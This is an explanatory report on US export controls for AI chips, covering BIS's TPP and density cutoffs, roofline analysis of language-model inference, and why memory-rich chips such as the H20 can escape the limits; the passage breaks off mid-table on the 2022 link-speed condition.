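# Why export limits on AI chips miss hardware built for particular model architectures

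## How US export limits on AI chips are written

US export controls on AI chips require companies to get a government licence before shipping certain processors to certain countries, chiefly China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, writes and administers the controls. It decides which processors to control mostly by a score for arithmetic speed, which anyone can calculate from a chip's published specifications. Nvidia's A100, a data-centre processor from 2020, scores 4,992, which is above the main limit of 4,800, so it needs a licence for China. Generating text with a language model depends more on memory than on arithmetic, so a designer making a chip only to do this with an existing model could give it fast memory and modest arithmetic speed. Suppose this chip scores 2,300. If its silicon is large enough, it falls outside the limits, even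 though it may well generate text faster than the A100.

### What the controls are for

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the first of these controls on 7 October 2022. When it revised them a year later, BIS (2023) said they were meant to prevent or limit further work on weapons of mass destruction, advanced weapons systems and high-tech surveillance. Developers train AI models on advanced chips, and the models can then help people design and use such weapons. BIS added that China wants the chips for models that would help its armed forces overtake those of the United States and allied countries. The most recent rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (BIS, 2026), keeps that reasoning and adds cyber-espionage, the theft of algorithms and disinformation to the dangers. In both texts, BIS is concerned with running models as well as building them. The distinction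 matters because a chip can be poor at building models but very good at running them.

Most advanced AI chips are made in Taiwan. US law applies to them through the foreign direct product rule, which can require a US licence for chips made abroad with US technology or software.

BIS uses numerical cutoffs, which cover chips from any firm, including chips nobody has designed yet. A list of forbidden products would soon have been out of date, since new designs appear every few months and a manufacturer can alter a product slightly and sell it under a new name. Cutoffs also let exporters classify their own products from a datasheet without asking BIS first, which matters given the volume of trade. One commenter said the 2022 rule affected tens of millions of components, programs and other items, each of which someone would have to analyse, mark or otherwise handle. Another complained that only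 a small group of specialists could fully understand the text. BIS disagreed, but in 2023, after long consultation with its industry advisory committees, it rewrote the chip entry to simplify the calculation.

The drawback of BIS publishing a cutoff is that every chip designer then knows exactly how much performance it can sell without a licence.

### What an AI chip does

A neural network is a large collection of numbers, called weights, and a procedure for combining them with an input. Nearly all of this procedure consists of repeatedly multiplying two numbers and adding the product to a running total. Engineers call this operation a multiply-accumulate, and BIS writes it as D = A × B + C. A layer that turns 4,096 input numbers into 4,096 output numbers needs about 16.8 million multiply-accumulates, one for each weight, and a large model has many such layers.

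Bit length is the number of binary digits a chip uses to hold each number. A 16-bit weight takes two bytes, and an 8-bit weight takes one. Shorter numbers are less precise, but the circuits that multiply them are smaller, and a chip that can handle both lengths often does twice as many operations per second at 8 bits as at 16. Models work fairly well despite the lost precision, so developers have moved towards shorter numbers.

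A processor also needs memory to hold the numbers it works on. Static random-access memory (SRAM) sits on the chip, next to the arithmetic circuits. It is very fast, but it takes up so much silicon that a designer can usually fit only a little. Dynamic random-access memory (DRAM) sits in separate chips and is slower, but it holds far more. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is DRAM stacked in layers, mounted beside the processor in the same package and joined to it by thousands of fine connections. The A100 has 40 megabytes of SRAM in its largest cache and at least 40 gigabytes of HBM, which is at least a thousand times as much. A model with 8 billion 16-bit weights fills 16 gigabytes, so its weights have to stay in the HBM, and the processor fetches them as it works. Memory bandwidth is the rate at which it can fetch them.

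When a model is too large for one chip, its operator spreads it over several, which pass partial results to one another. Interconnect bandwidth is the rate at which a chip exchanges data with devices outside its package. In 2022, BIS used this rate as a criterion for which chips to control, but it has since dropped the criterion from the control list entry.

Most AI work runs on graphics processing units (GPUs), which Nvidia and its competitors first built to draw images in video games. A GPU has thousands of small arithmetic units that work at the same time. Software determines what they compute, so the same GPU can sort photographs or run a chatbot. This flexibility requires extra silicon and energy, because part of the chip fetches and schedules instructions and part is for functions that a given model never needs.

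A specialised chip is less flexible because its designer chooses a narrow set of operations or models and devotes the silicon to them. Google designed its tensor processing units (TPUs) around the multiplication of large matrices, but they are only mildly specialised and still run many kinds of model. In the most extreme case, a designer could fix the structure of a single model permanently in the circuits.

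The ways a designer can specialise a chip depend on the model's architecture, the structure that determines which operations the chip must perform. Convolutional networks, which dominated image recognition in the 2010s, slide a small grid of weights across a picture, reusing the same few weights at every position. Transformers, which Google researchers introduced in 2017, underlie today's large language models. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, a step called attention draws in information from other tokens, and large matrices of weights then transform the result. The model has far more weights than a typical convolutional network, and when it generates text it also keeps a record of earlier tokens that grows with the text.

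Training sets a model's weights. The developer runs examples through the network, measures the error and adjusts the weights slightly, over and over. For a leading model, this takes thousands of linked chips. Inference is the use of the finished model, whose weights stay fixed. A handful of chips may be enough to answer one request, but a popular service needs a great many.

Language model inference has two stages that load a chip very differently. In the first, prefill, the chip processes the tokens of the user's prompt in parallel, fetching each weight from memory once and using it for the whole prompt. In the second, decode, the chip produces the answer one token at a time, since each token depends on the one before. If it is serving a single user, it has to go through the model's weights again for every token and does only one multiply-accumulate with most of them, so its arithmetic circuits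 spend much of their time waiting for memory. The design of the imaginary chip that scored 2,300 takes advantage of this.

### How BIS scores a chip

The score has the name total processing performance, or TPP. Its definition stands in the technical notes to ECCN 3A090, the entry on the US control list that defines which advanced computing chips are controlled. (An ECCN, or Export Control Classification Number, is the label of one entry on that list.) The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) contains the entry in full, and the formula is short:

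TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-accumulates per second, in trillions. The formula includes a 2 because chip makers conventionally count each multiply-accumulate as two operations, a multiplication and an addition. A datasheet figure of 300 trillion operations per second therefore already includes the 2, and the reader only needs to multiply it by the bit length.

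Multiplying by the bit length puts chips that use short numbers and chips that use long ones on the same scale. In BIS's example, a chip reaches 4,800 with 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits or with 300 trillion at 16 bits. If the two inputs to a multiplication differ in length, the calculation uses the longer one, so multiplying 4-bit weights by 16-bit data counts as a 16-bit operation. The length of the running total does not affect the result.

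Many chips work at several bit lengths, and BIS uses whichever gives the highest TPP. It calculates TPP from the chip's theoretical peak rate, which it assumes to be the highest figure the manufacturer claims in its literature. Real programs rarely reach that peak, and TPP does not account for how close they come, which varies a good deal with the program and the chip.

Some chips can skip multiplications by zero, so they process a sparse matrix, in which many of the weights are zero, faster than a dense one. Their makers often advertise the sparse rate, but BIS counts only the dense rate for a chip that can process both. BIS also adds up the TPP of all the processing units on the integrated circuit, so a designer cannot lower the score by dividing the arithmetic among many small cores.

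The A100 shows how these rules fit together. Nvidia rates it at 312 trillion dense operations per second at 16 bits:

312 × 16 = 4,992

At 8 bits, Nvidia lists a dense rate of 624 trillion operations per second, and 624 × 8 is again 4,992. At 64 bits, which scientific computing uses but AI rarely does, the rate is 19.5 trillion and the product is 1,248. BIS ignores this product because it is lower. Nvidia also advertises 624 trillion sparse operations per second at 16 bits, which would double the score to 9,984, but the rule counts only dense operations. The A100's TPP is therefore 4,992, about 4 per cent above the limit of 4,800.

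If the rules limited only TPP, a company could sell two half-sized chips in place of one controlled chip. BIS therefore uses a second number, performance density, which is TPP divided by the "applicable die area" in square millimetres. (A die is a single piece of silicon.) The applicable area covers all logic dies made with non-planar transistors, the three-dimensional kind used in advanced chips. It includes SRAM on those dies but excludes separate DRAM chips and silicon from older, planar processes, so a designer cannot lower the density by adding cheap silicon.

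The A100's die measures 826 square millimetres, so its density is 4,992 ÷ 826, or about 6.04. If the chip were cut in half, each half would have a TPP of 2,496, far below 4,800, but the same density. The table shows why each half would still be controlled.

| Paragraph of ECCN 3A090 | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a.1 | 4,800 or more | any |
| 3A090.a.2 | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
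| 3A090.b.1 | 2,400 or more, but under 4,800 | 1.6 or more, but under 5.92 |
| 3A090.b.2 | 1,600 or more | 3.2 or more, but under 5.92 |

These figures are still in force. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) takes its definition of TPP from the same technical note. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's summary of the November 2026 rule, lists later changes, none of which affects the cutoffs.

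The half-sized A100 falls under 3A090.a.2. A quarter-sized A100, with a TPP of 1,248, would fall outside the controls, but a buyer would have to wire together four packages to match one full A100.

A designer can also avoid the controls by spreading the arithmetic over more silicon. Below a TPP of 1,600 there is no limit on density. Between 1,600 and 2,400 the density has to stay under 3.2, so a chip just short of 2,400 needs about 750 square millimetres of die, and the imaginary chip with a TPP of 2,300 needs about 720. Dies that large are common in the field, and the machines that print the circuits can make a single die of roughly 860 square millimetres. From 2,400 up to 4,800 the density has to stay under 1.6, which takes at least 1,500 square millimetres and, near the top of the range, about 3,000. No conventional single die is that big, so the designer would have to put several in one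 package. In practice, 2,400 is the ceiling for an uncontrolled data-centre chip with a single conventional die.

Besides GPUs, BIS lists TPUs, neural processors, in-memory processors, vision processors, text processors and application-specific integrated circuits among the chips that 3A090 covers. Specialised chips are not exempt, and BIS judges them by the same two numbers as GPUs.

One exemption does depend on what a chip is for. Neither paragraph covers a chip with a TPP below 4,800 if its maker neither designs nor markets it for data centres, which exempts most graphics cards for games. A server or other device can also be controlled because of the chip inside it.

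Memory has its own paragraph, 3A090.c, which controls HBM with a bandwidth above 2 gigabytes per second for each square millimetre of its package. This paragraph stops applying once a manufacturer packages the HBM with a processor in a product whose main function is processing. The product's classification then depends on its TPP and performance density. A Chinese company that cannot buy a stack of HBM without a licence may therefore be able to buy the same stack attached to a processor that scores low enough on those two measures.

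### What happens to a controlled chip

A chip that meets one of the tests in the table can still be sold abroad. BIS's requirements depend on the chip, the destination and the buyer, and there are three possible outcomes.

An exporter may not need a licence if the chip falls below every threshold in the table, or if the requirement covers neither the buyer nor the destination country. Following the November 2026 rule, Morrison Foerster list the controlled destinations as three groups of countries and five individual ones: Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. China belongs to Country Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo. An exporter also needs a licence to ship to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in a D:5 country or Macau, wherever the chips are going. Even if a chip's score is low enough to avoid a licence under this entry, separate rules on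 military and other barred users can still block the sale.

If an exporter needs a licence, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) may review the application case by case, without leaning towards approval or denial. Since January 2026, chips exported from the United States to China and Macau have been eligible for this review if their TPP is under 21,000 and their total DRAM bandwidth is under 6,500 gigabytes per second. BIS gave Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. Based on the makers' datasheets, the H200 has a TPP of about 15,800 and the MI325X about 20,900, so although the rule uses numerical limits, BIS seems to have chosen the TPP limit with these chips in mind.

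The conditions are demanding. The chip must already be on sale in the United States, and the applicant must certify that exports will not delay any order from an American customer or divert factory capacity from chips for American users. Shipments to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the company ships to US customers. The Chinese recipient must screen its own customers, including remote users, and an independent laboratory in the United States must test samples from each shipment to confirm the chips' specifications. An applicant that meets every condition may still be refused.

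Everything else bound for China falls under a presumption of denial, which means BIS refuses a licence unless the applicant persuades it otherwise. The presumption covers chips above the January 2026 limits and some below them. An H200 sent from California gets a case-by-case review, but one sent from Taiwan falls under the presumption, as does one that a Chinese company wants for a data centre outside China. BIS expected the January 2026 change to bring about 100 more licence applications a year, because exporters are more likely to apply when denial is not presumed.

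A manufacturer whose chip falls below the 3A090 thresholds can take orders from China as it would from anywhere else. If the chip falls in the case-by-case range, the manufacturer has to wait for a decision on each application and meet conditions that its customers may dislike. Under a presumption of denial, it can hardly count on a sale. Designers therefore have a strong reason to keep chips below the thresholds, even if that reduces performance.

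### Rule changes, October 2022 to November 2026

- 7 October 2022: BIS issues the first controls and creates ECCN 3A090, with limits on arithmetic and on data links.
- 17 November 2023: The revision that BIS published in October takes effect, with new paragraphs .a and .b and a longer list of countries.
- April 2024: The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* corrects and clarifies the 2023 text.
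- December 2024: The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024) refines the chip controls and adds HBM to them.
- 15 January 2025: The Bureau of Industry and Security publishes the AI Diffusion Rule, with a worldwide licence requirement for 3A090.a chips and a control on some model weights.
- 16 January 2025: BIS tells chip factories and packaging firms to presume that advanced logic chips fall under 3A090.a unless they can establish otherwise.
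- 11 February 2025: BIS corrects the licence table in ECCN 3A090.
- May 2025: BIS announces that it will not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule.
- 8 December 2025: President Trump announces that H200 and MI325X chips may go to China for a 25 per cent fee, according to the law firm Pillsbury.
- 15 January 2026: BIS opens case-by-case review for chips up to that level.
- April 2026: The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) postpones a deadline in the January 2025 rule for factories and packaging firms.
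- 31 May 2026: BIS confirms that Chinese-headquartered companies abroad are subject to the licence requirement, in guidance that Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* describes.
- 19 November 2026: BIS's rule on remote access to chips takes effect and formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule.

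## Why one performance figure cannot rank chips for every kind of model

TPP measures how fast a chip could calculate if it never had to wait for data. In practice chips do wait, and how long depends on the model. Some models do hundreds of calculations with each number they fetch from memory, while others do one. A chip with fast arithmetic and ordinary memory can therefore be faster than another chip on one model and slower on a different one, so no single figure can rank the two chips correctly for both models.

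### The roofline model

Engineers usually work out which resource holds a program back with a method that Williams, Waterman and Patterson (2008), in *Roofline*, devised for ordinary computer processors. It needs two facts about the chip, its peak arithmetic speed and its memory bandwidth, and one fact about the program: the number of operations it performs per byte it moves to or from memory. AI engineers call this number arithmetic intensity. The model fits on one line:

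attainable speed = the smaller of (peak arithmetic speed) and (arithmetic intensity × memory bandwidth)

Suppose a chip can do 100 trillion operations per second and fetch 1 trillion bytes per second from memory. A program that does 10 operations per byte can run at no more than 10 trillion operations per second, a tenth of the peak, and doubling the chip's arithmetic speed would not help. A program that does 500 operations per byte can reach the peak, and faster memory would not speed it up. The two limits meet at 100 operations per byte, which is the chip's peak speed divided by its memory bandwidth. This is called the ridge point because a graph of maximum speed against operations per byte slopes up and then goes flat, like a roof. Programs below it are called memory-bound, and programs above it are called compute-bound.

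An example in *Roofline* shows the trouble with judging a chip by its peak speed. AMD followed a two-core Opteron processor with a four-core version that had slightly more than four times the peak speed but the same memory bandwidth. The ridge point, which is the minimum number of operations per byte a program needs to reach peak speed, rose from 1.0 to 4.4. Programs that did one operation per byte or fewer gained nothing from the new chip.

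The formula gives an upper limit that real programs approach but rarely reach. It assumes that the chip calculates and fetches data at the same time. JAX's *All About Rooflines*, a chapter of an online textbook by Google engineers, shows that doing one after the other would at most double the job's time.

### How much arithmetic each kind of model does per byte

Suppose a transformer processes a batch of B tokens, each a list of D numbers, in a layer that turns each list into F numbers. The layer has D × F weights and performs 2BDF operations. If every number takes one byte, the chip has to move BD bytes of input, DF bytes of weights and BF bytes of output, so:

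arithmetic intensity = 2BDF ÷ (BD + DF + BF)

When B is much smaller than D and F, the weights make up nearly all the bytes. The intensity is then close to 2B, because the chip fetches each weight once and uses it for B tokens, at two operations per token. Using 16-bit numbers doubles the bytes, so the intensity falls to about B.

Decode for a single user means B = 1, so the chip does about 2 operations per byte. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) also puts decode at one to two operations per byte. In prefill, B is the length of the prompt. A typical width for a model with 70 billion weights is 8,192. With D and F both set to that width and a prompt of 1,000 tokens, the formula gives about 1,600 operations per byte. This is about 800 times the intensity of decode, although the weights and the arithmetic per token are the same. Ma and Patterson (2026) treat training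 as similar to prefill in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* because it also processes many tokens in parallel.

A convolutional layer might take 128 numbers at each of 28 × 28 positions, slide a 3 × 3 grid of weights over them and produce another 128 numbers at each position. This requires 2 × 9 × 128 × 128 × 784 operations, or about 231 million. At 8 bits per number, the input and the output take about 100,000 bytes each and the weights about 147,000. The intensity is about 660 operations per byte, even for a single picture, because the layer uses every weight 784 times.

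*Accelerating the Evolution of AI Export Controls* (Gupta and Reddie, 2023) based an early criticism of the US cutoffs on this contrast. It argued that convolutional networks have high intensity and transformers have low intensity, so limits that copy the profile of a general-purpose chip can miss chips that run only some kinds of model well. That conclusion holds up, but the contrast is too coarse, because the name of an architecture is only a rough guide to the hardware it needs. Although transformers have low intensity in decode, they do more operations per byte than the convolution above when they read a long prompt. Some convolutional networks for phones apply a separate grid to each of the 128 channels without mixing them, which cuts the intensity of the same layer to about 9.

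### One model on two chips

Nvidia's H100 and H20 belong to the same generation, and Nvidia designed the H20 for China, to fit under the 2023 cutoffs. Nvidia's datasheet lists the H100 at 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations per second, with 80 gigabytes of memory and a bandwidth of 3.35 terabytes per second. The arithmetic figure assumes sparse matrices, and the dense rate is half as high, at 1,979 trillion. *Together with SGLang* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a report from engineers who run models on H20s at the Chinese company Ant Group, lists the H20 at 296 trillion operations per second, with 96 gigabytes of memory and a bandwidth of 4 terabytes per second. Multiplying the dense rates by 8 bits gives the H100 a TPP of 15,832 and the H20 a TPP of 2,368.

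Now take a model with 70 billion 8-bit weights. They fill 70 gigabytes, so the model just fits on either chip. Each token needs about one multiply-accumulate per weight, or 140 billion operations, and a prompt of 1,000 tokens needs 140 trillion. At the rated speeds, reading the prompt takes:

H100: 140 ÷ 1,979 = 0.071 seconds

H20: 140 ÷ 296 = 0.473 seconds

Both chips can fetch the weights in about 0.02 seconds while they calculate, so arithmetic sets the pace. In decode for a single user, fetching the 70 gigabytes for each token takes:

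H100: 70 ÷ 3,350 = 0.0209 seconds, or 48 tokens per second

H20: 70 ÷ 4,000 = 0.0175 seconds, or 57 tokens per second

When the model is writing its answer, the arithmetic takes less than half a millisecond on either chip, so memory limits the speed. The H20 is 6.7 times slower than the other chip at reading the prompt but 19 per cent faster at writing the answer. The other chip's TPP score is also 6.7 times the H20's, so TPP matches the difference in reading speed but ranks the two chips in the wrong order for writing.

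The length of the answer determines which chip finishes a whole request first. The H20 takes 0.4 seconds longer than the H100 to process the prompt but writes each token 3.4 milliseconds faster, so it catches up after about 118 tokens, roughly a paragraph. If the answer is a single word, the H100 finishes in less than a fifth of the time.

Patel, Nishball and Xie (2023) reported in *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions* that one of Nvidia's new chips for China was over 20 per cent faster than the H100 at running language models. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, later repeated the figure for the H20 when arguing for tighter controls, but it cites Patel and colleagues, so it is not independent evidence. The figure is very close to the ratio of the two chips' memory bandwidths. It is believable for decode with few users but cannot be true for processing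 long prompts.

### Serving many users at once

Most operators group requests from many users into a batch, so that the chip fetches each weight once and uses it for all of them. This raises the intensity of decode to about 2 operations per byte for each user in the batch. The H100's ridge point at 8 bits is 1,979 ÷ 3.35, or about 591 operations per byte, which takes a batch of about 295 users to reach. The H20's ridge point is 74, which takes 37 users. At batch sizes between those two, the same operation is memory-bound on the H100 and compute-bound on the H20. *KernelSight-LM* (2026) gives the possibility of such a switch as one reason why performance is hard to predict from one generation of GPUs to the next.

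| Work, with 8-bit numbers | Operations per byte | What limits the H100 | What limits the H20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolution, one picture | about 660 | arithmetic | arithmetic |
| Prefill, 1,000 tokens | about 1,600 | arithmetic | arithmetic |
| Decode, 1 user | 2 | memory | memory |
| Decode, 32 users | about 64 | memory | memory |
| Decode, 100 users | about 195 | memory | arithmetic |

In the 70-billion-weight example, the H20's arithmetic speed limits its output to about 2,100 tokens per second across all users. The H100 passes that rate at about 44 users, and as more are added its output rises towards 6.7 times the H20's. By this estimate, the H20 decodes faster only in small batches.

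However, the count omits the key-value cache, a record of earlier tokens kept separately for each user. Because each user's cache is different, batching cannot let users share a single fetch of it. JAX analyzes an operation of this kind, with a different matrix for each request, and finds that it stays near 2 operations per byte at any batch size. Many newer models raise this ratio by letting several parts of the attention step share one record, but adding users still doesn't increase it.

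The record also takes up memory. In a model laid out like Meta's Llama 3 70B, it comes to about 164 kilobytes per token at 8 bits, or 0.66 gigabytes for a conversation of 4,000 tokens. After the weights, the H100 has 10 gigabytes left, enough for 15 such conversations, and the H20 has 26 gigabytes, enough for 39. Both chips are memory-bound at those batch sizes. Each can read its whole memory in about 24 milliseconds, so the H100 can produce at most about 630 tokens per second and the H20 about 1,630. This exaggerates the H20's lead over a real H100 installation, because an operator with eight H100s would divide the weights among them and free most of each chip's memory for records. Memory size still matters in practice. LMSYS's *Pushing the Limits of Serving DeepSeek‑V4‑Pro* (2026) describes a system that used 141-gigabyte H20s for decode and 96-gigabyte H20s for prefill.

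Zhang and colleagues' measurements on the H20 match the pattern the roofline model predicts. They ran DeepSeek-R1, a large Chinese reasoning model, and found that each chip produced 675 tokens per second with 32 requests and 714 with 48, so 50 per cent more requests raised output by only 6 per cent. They also tried speculative decoding, in which a quick method guesses the next few tokens and the full model checks them in parallel. Checking more guesses takes extra arithmetic but reduces how often the chip must read from memory. With one request per chip, a longer run of guesses raised the speed from 43 to 52 tokens per second, because the chip had unused arithmetic capacity. With 32 requests, longer guesses cut the speed from 675 to 554. The team did not run the same test on an H100, so their results support the mechanism but neither confirm nor refute the 20 per cent figure.

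### Stating the problem formally

Let m(c) be the rated figure for a chip c, in this case its TPP, and let T be the cutoff. The rule controls the chip if m(c) is at least T. Performance density adds a second test, but its numerator is also TPP. The government cares about U(c,w), the chip's usefulness on a workload w, which one could measure in tokens per second. For each workload that matters, the government would want to require a licence once usefulness reaches some level u(w).

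An export limit under-captures a chip when the chip's performance figure m(c) is below the threshold T, but its usefulness U(c,w) is at least u(w) for some workload that matters. It over-captures a chip when m(c) is at or above T, but U(c,w) is below u(w) for every workload that matters.

A single cutoff can avoid both errors only if every chip that should need a licence has a higher m(c) than every chip that should not. The roofline model shows when this is likely. If a workload's intensity is above every chip's ridge point, usefulness is proportional to peak arithmetic speed, so TPP ranks the chips correctly. When the intensity is below every ridge point, usefulness is proportional to memory bandwidth, which TPP does not include.

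SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA H200 SXM* lists the H200 with the same 1,979 trillion operations per second as Nvidia's H100 but a higher bandwidth of 4.8 terabytes per second. The two chips have the same TPP, but the H200 would write the 70-billion-weight model's answers 43 per cent faster. A chip with a higher TPP can also be slower. *Whack-a-Chip* (2024), a critique of the controls, calculates a TPP of about 5,285 from a rated speed that matches Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card for games. That is more than twice the H20's TPP and high enough to need a licence. But the card has only about a quarter of the H20's bandwidth, so with a model small enough to fit on both, the H20 would write about four times as fast for a single user.

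Lowering T to 2,300 would cover the H20, but it would also cover any data-centre chip with the same arithmetic speed and slow memory, even though such a chip might be of little use for running language models. A designer could then build a chip that scores 2,250 and has faster memory than the H20.

If every chip had the same ratio of arithmetic to bandwidth, TPP would rank them correctly for every workload, and general-purpose GPUs of one generation used to be fairly alike in this respect. TPP is also a reasonable guide to a chip's value for training large models from scratch, which is mostly compute-bound. But a published cutoff gives designers a reason to change the ratio. In *Chip Architectures Under Advanced Computing Sanctions*, Ning and Wentzlaff (2025) searched possible designs that comply with the rules and compared the best of them with a restricted chip. The best designs gained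 only 4 per cent in prefill but 27 per cent in decode, roughly as expected if the rules limit arithmetic but not memory. They also found that adding details of a chip's architecture to the usual measures narrowed the spread of possible workload speeds by up to 42.4 times, compared with using theoretical arithmetic speed alone.

A chip that is good only at decode (generating the output) is still useful, because other chips can handle prefill (processing the prompt). Ma and Patterson note that the two stages often run on different servers, so a buyer can combine a few chips that have strong arithmetic with many that have fast memory. Export limits that miss chips suited to even one important workload therefore leave a gap that matters.

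### Rated speed and delivered speed

Developers measure how far a chip falls short of its rated speed with model FLOPs utilisation, or MFU. (A FLOP is a floating-point operation, a calculation on numbers with a fractional part.) The definition is:

MFU = tokens per second × operations the model needs per token ÷ the chip's rated peak speed

Only the operations that the model strictly needs count, so wasted or repeated work lowers the result.

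In the single-user decode example, the H100 generates 48 tokens per second at 140 billion operations each, or 6.7 trillion operations per second. The H20 reaches 8 trillion. The rated peak overstates delivered speed by a factor of about 295 on the H100 and 37 on the H20.

Some of the difference remains even when memory does not limit performance. According to the JAX textbook, Nvidia's H100 and the later B200 usually reach 80 to 85 per cent of their claimed peak, while Google's TPUs get closer to 95 per cent. A TPU may therefore be 12 to 19 per cent faster in practice than an Nvidia chip with equal TPP. The textbook's writers come from Google, however.

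Zhang and colleagues' results allow an estimate of the H20's MFU in commercial use. DeepSeek-R1 uses about 37 billion of its weights for each token, so a token takes about 74 billion operations. Each server of eight H20s read 16,500 prompt tokens per second, an MFU of about 52 per cent. In decode, each chip generated 714 tokens per second, an MFU of about 18 per cent, even after the team had put a lot of work into the software.

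Uncertainty about MFU also affects policy arguments. The Institute for Progress estimated that Tencent, another Chinese company, would have needed four to nine months to train its Hunyuan-Large model on fewer than about 2,700 H20s, assuming an MFU between 40 and 90 per cent. It added that the true minimum was probably close to nine months. Chipmakers' own comparisons can be even less accurate. Nvidia has advertised its Blackwell chips as 30 times better than the H200 at inference. The Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) adjusted for price and the favourable test conditions, and estimated that the chips were roughly equal on many inference workloads and that Blackwell was at most five times better on the workloads that suit it best.

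### Why a well-chosen cutoff drifts

Even if BIS picked a T that separated worrying chips from harmless ones for all of one year's AI work, the choice would still depend on that year's mix of workloads, which changes over time. JAX's *How to Scale Your Model* says that only five years before it was written, the field had a wide range of architectures, with convolutional networks and several other designs alongside transformers.

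Reasoning models, which write long chains of intermediate steps before they answer, have since moved much of the work into decode. If the 70-billion-weight model writes 10,000 tokens in response to a 1,000-token prompt, an H100 needs about 209 seconds for one user and an H20 needs about 175 seconds. Processing the prompt, which the H100 does much faster, takes less than half a second on either chip.

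The same shift has reached training. In reinforcement learning, a developer has the model write many attempts at a problem, scores them and adjusts the weights to favour the better ones. Writing the attempts is ordinary decode, and *EfficientRollout* (2026) found that it took nearly 70 per cent of the total time on average. A chip with modest arithmetic speed and fast memory can therefore do a large part of what now counts as training, even if it would be poor at training a model from scratch.

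Mixture-of-experts models divide most of their weights into groups, called experts, and use only a few for each token. DeepSeek-V3 has 256 experts in a layer and sends each token to 8 of them, plus one that all tokens share. An average expert therefore handles one thirty-second of the tokens in a batch, so the batch has to be 32 times larger than in a dense model before the expert layers become compute-bound. That takes about 1,200 tokens on an H20 and about 9,500 on an H100. DeepSeek-R1 has the same design, which helps to explain Zhang and colleagues' results with speculative decoding. Their 16 chips, each handling 32 requests with two candidate tokens per request, processed 1,024 tokens at once, just below the H20's threshold. More candidate tokens per request took the batch above it. On an H100, a batch of 1,024 tokens would still leave most of the arithmetic capacity unused.

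Some other architectures make arithmetic speed matter more than it does for transformers. A state-space model, such as Mamba, keeps a summary of fixed size instead of the transformer's growing record. It still has to fetch its weights for every token, so decode for a single user remains memory-bound. But longer conversations don't take up more memory or add to memory traffic, so an operator can serve much larger batches, which depend more on arithmetic speed. Diffusion models, which produce a whole picture or passage at once and then refine it in steps, increase only the demand for arithmetic, according to Ma and Patterson. If either design replaced the transformer, TPP would become a better guide to a chip's usefulness, and the H20 would become less useful.

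Software changes can also make a chip already in use faster without changing its TPP. LMSYS stored most of its model's weights at 4 bits while the H20s calculated at 8. Halving the bytes per weight nearly doubles the attainable decode speed for a single user.

Chips' arithmetic speed has also grown faster than their memory bandwidth. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, traced Nvidia's data-centre chips from the mid-2000s to 2025. 16-bit arithmetic speed doubled every 1.43 years and memory bandwidth only about every 3.3 to 3.4 years, so the ratio between them doubled roughly every two and a half years. With each generation, a larger share of a chip's rated speed goes unused during decode. A designer who wants a low TPP can give up that share with little effect on customers who mainly generate text.

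## The 2022 limit on data links and the wafer-sized chip

For about its first year, ECCN 3A090 covered a chip only if it both calculated quickly and exchanged data quickly with other chips. The second condition let two kinds of chip through. Nvidia made GPUs for China with full arithmetic speed and slower links, and the American company Cerebras made a chip so large that it needed links much less. In September 2023, Gupta and Reddie used the Cerebras chip to argue that the limits missed hardware built for particular kinds of model. They were probably right that the chip fell outside the limits, but it was much less specialised than they thought.

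### A test with two conditions

The Bureau of Industry and Security (2022) set the link condition at 600 gigabytes per second. This counted transfers in both directions over all of a chip's inputs and outputs, except those to volatile memory such as DRAM. The arithmetic condition was a score of 4,800, calculated much as TPP is today. Nvidia's A100 has links of 600 gigabytes per second and scores 4,992, so it only just met both conditions. A chip also met the link condition if it could be programmed to reach 600, so a manufacturer could not avoid the limit by switching off some of the links in software.

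A chip had to meet both conditions to be covered. The entry applied to chips with the stated link rate "and any of the following", then listed four ways to reach 4,800: ordinary digital processors, arrays of simple units such as multiply-accumulate circuits, analog circuits, or a mixture. The word "any" applied only to those four. In the same rule, BIS wrote a weaker entry, 3A991.p, for chips with 8 trillion operations per second "or" links of 150 gigabytes per second, so the "and" in the stricter entry was evidently deliberate. A fast chip with slow links fell under the weaker entry. Its exporter needed a licence for Iran, Syria or North Korea but usually not for China, unless the chip was going into a Chinese supercomputer.

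Gupta and Reddie list the same conditions but join them with "or". They also omit the bit length and give the arithmetic cutoff as 4,800 trillion operations per second, which is sixteen times too high for 16-bit operations. The "or" is the more serious error because it undermines their own example. If either condition had been enough, the Cerebras chip would have needed a licence because of its arithmetic speed alone. Their conclusion that it needed no licence depends on the actual rule, which requires both conditions.

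### GPUs with slower links

Data links matter when a model is split across several chips. Suppose eight chips share a model that has 70 billion 16-bit weights in 80 layers and is 8,192 numbers wide, and each chip holds an eighth of every layer. For each token, a chip does about 219 million operations per layer. Twice in each layer, the chips add up their partial results and give the total to all eight. With a common method for this step, each chip sends about 57 kilobytes per token per layer.

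Nvidia's A800 and H800 were the A100 and H100 with slower links, cut to 400 gigabytes per second from 600 on the A100 and 900 on the H100. Their arithmetic scores did not change, so the H800's was still more than three times the cutoff. Gupta and Reddie describe the A800 series as having a fraction of the A100's power, but it did AI arithmetic just as fast. The table uses rated speeds to estimate how much the slower links delay the eight-chip example, with times in microseconds per token per layer.

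| Chip | Calculating | Sending | Total, one after the other | Total, both at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 0.70 | 0.19 | 0.89 | 0.70 |
| A800 | 0.70 | 0.29 | 0.99 | 0.70 |
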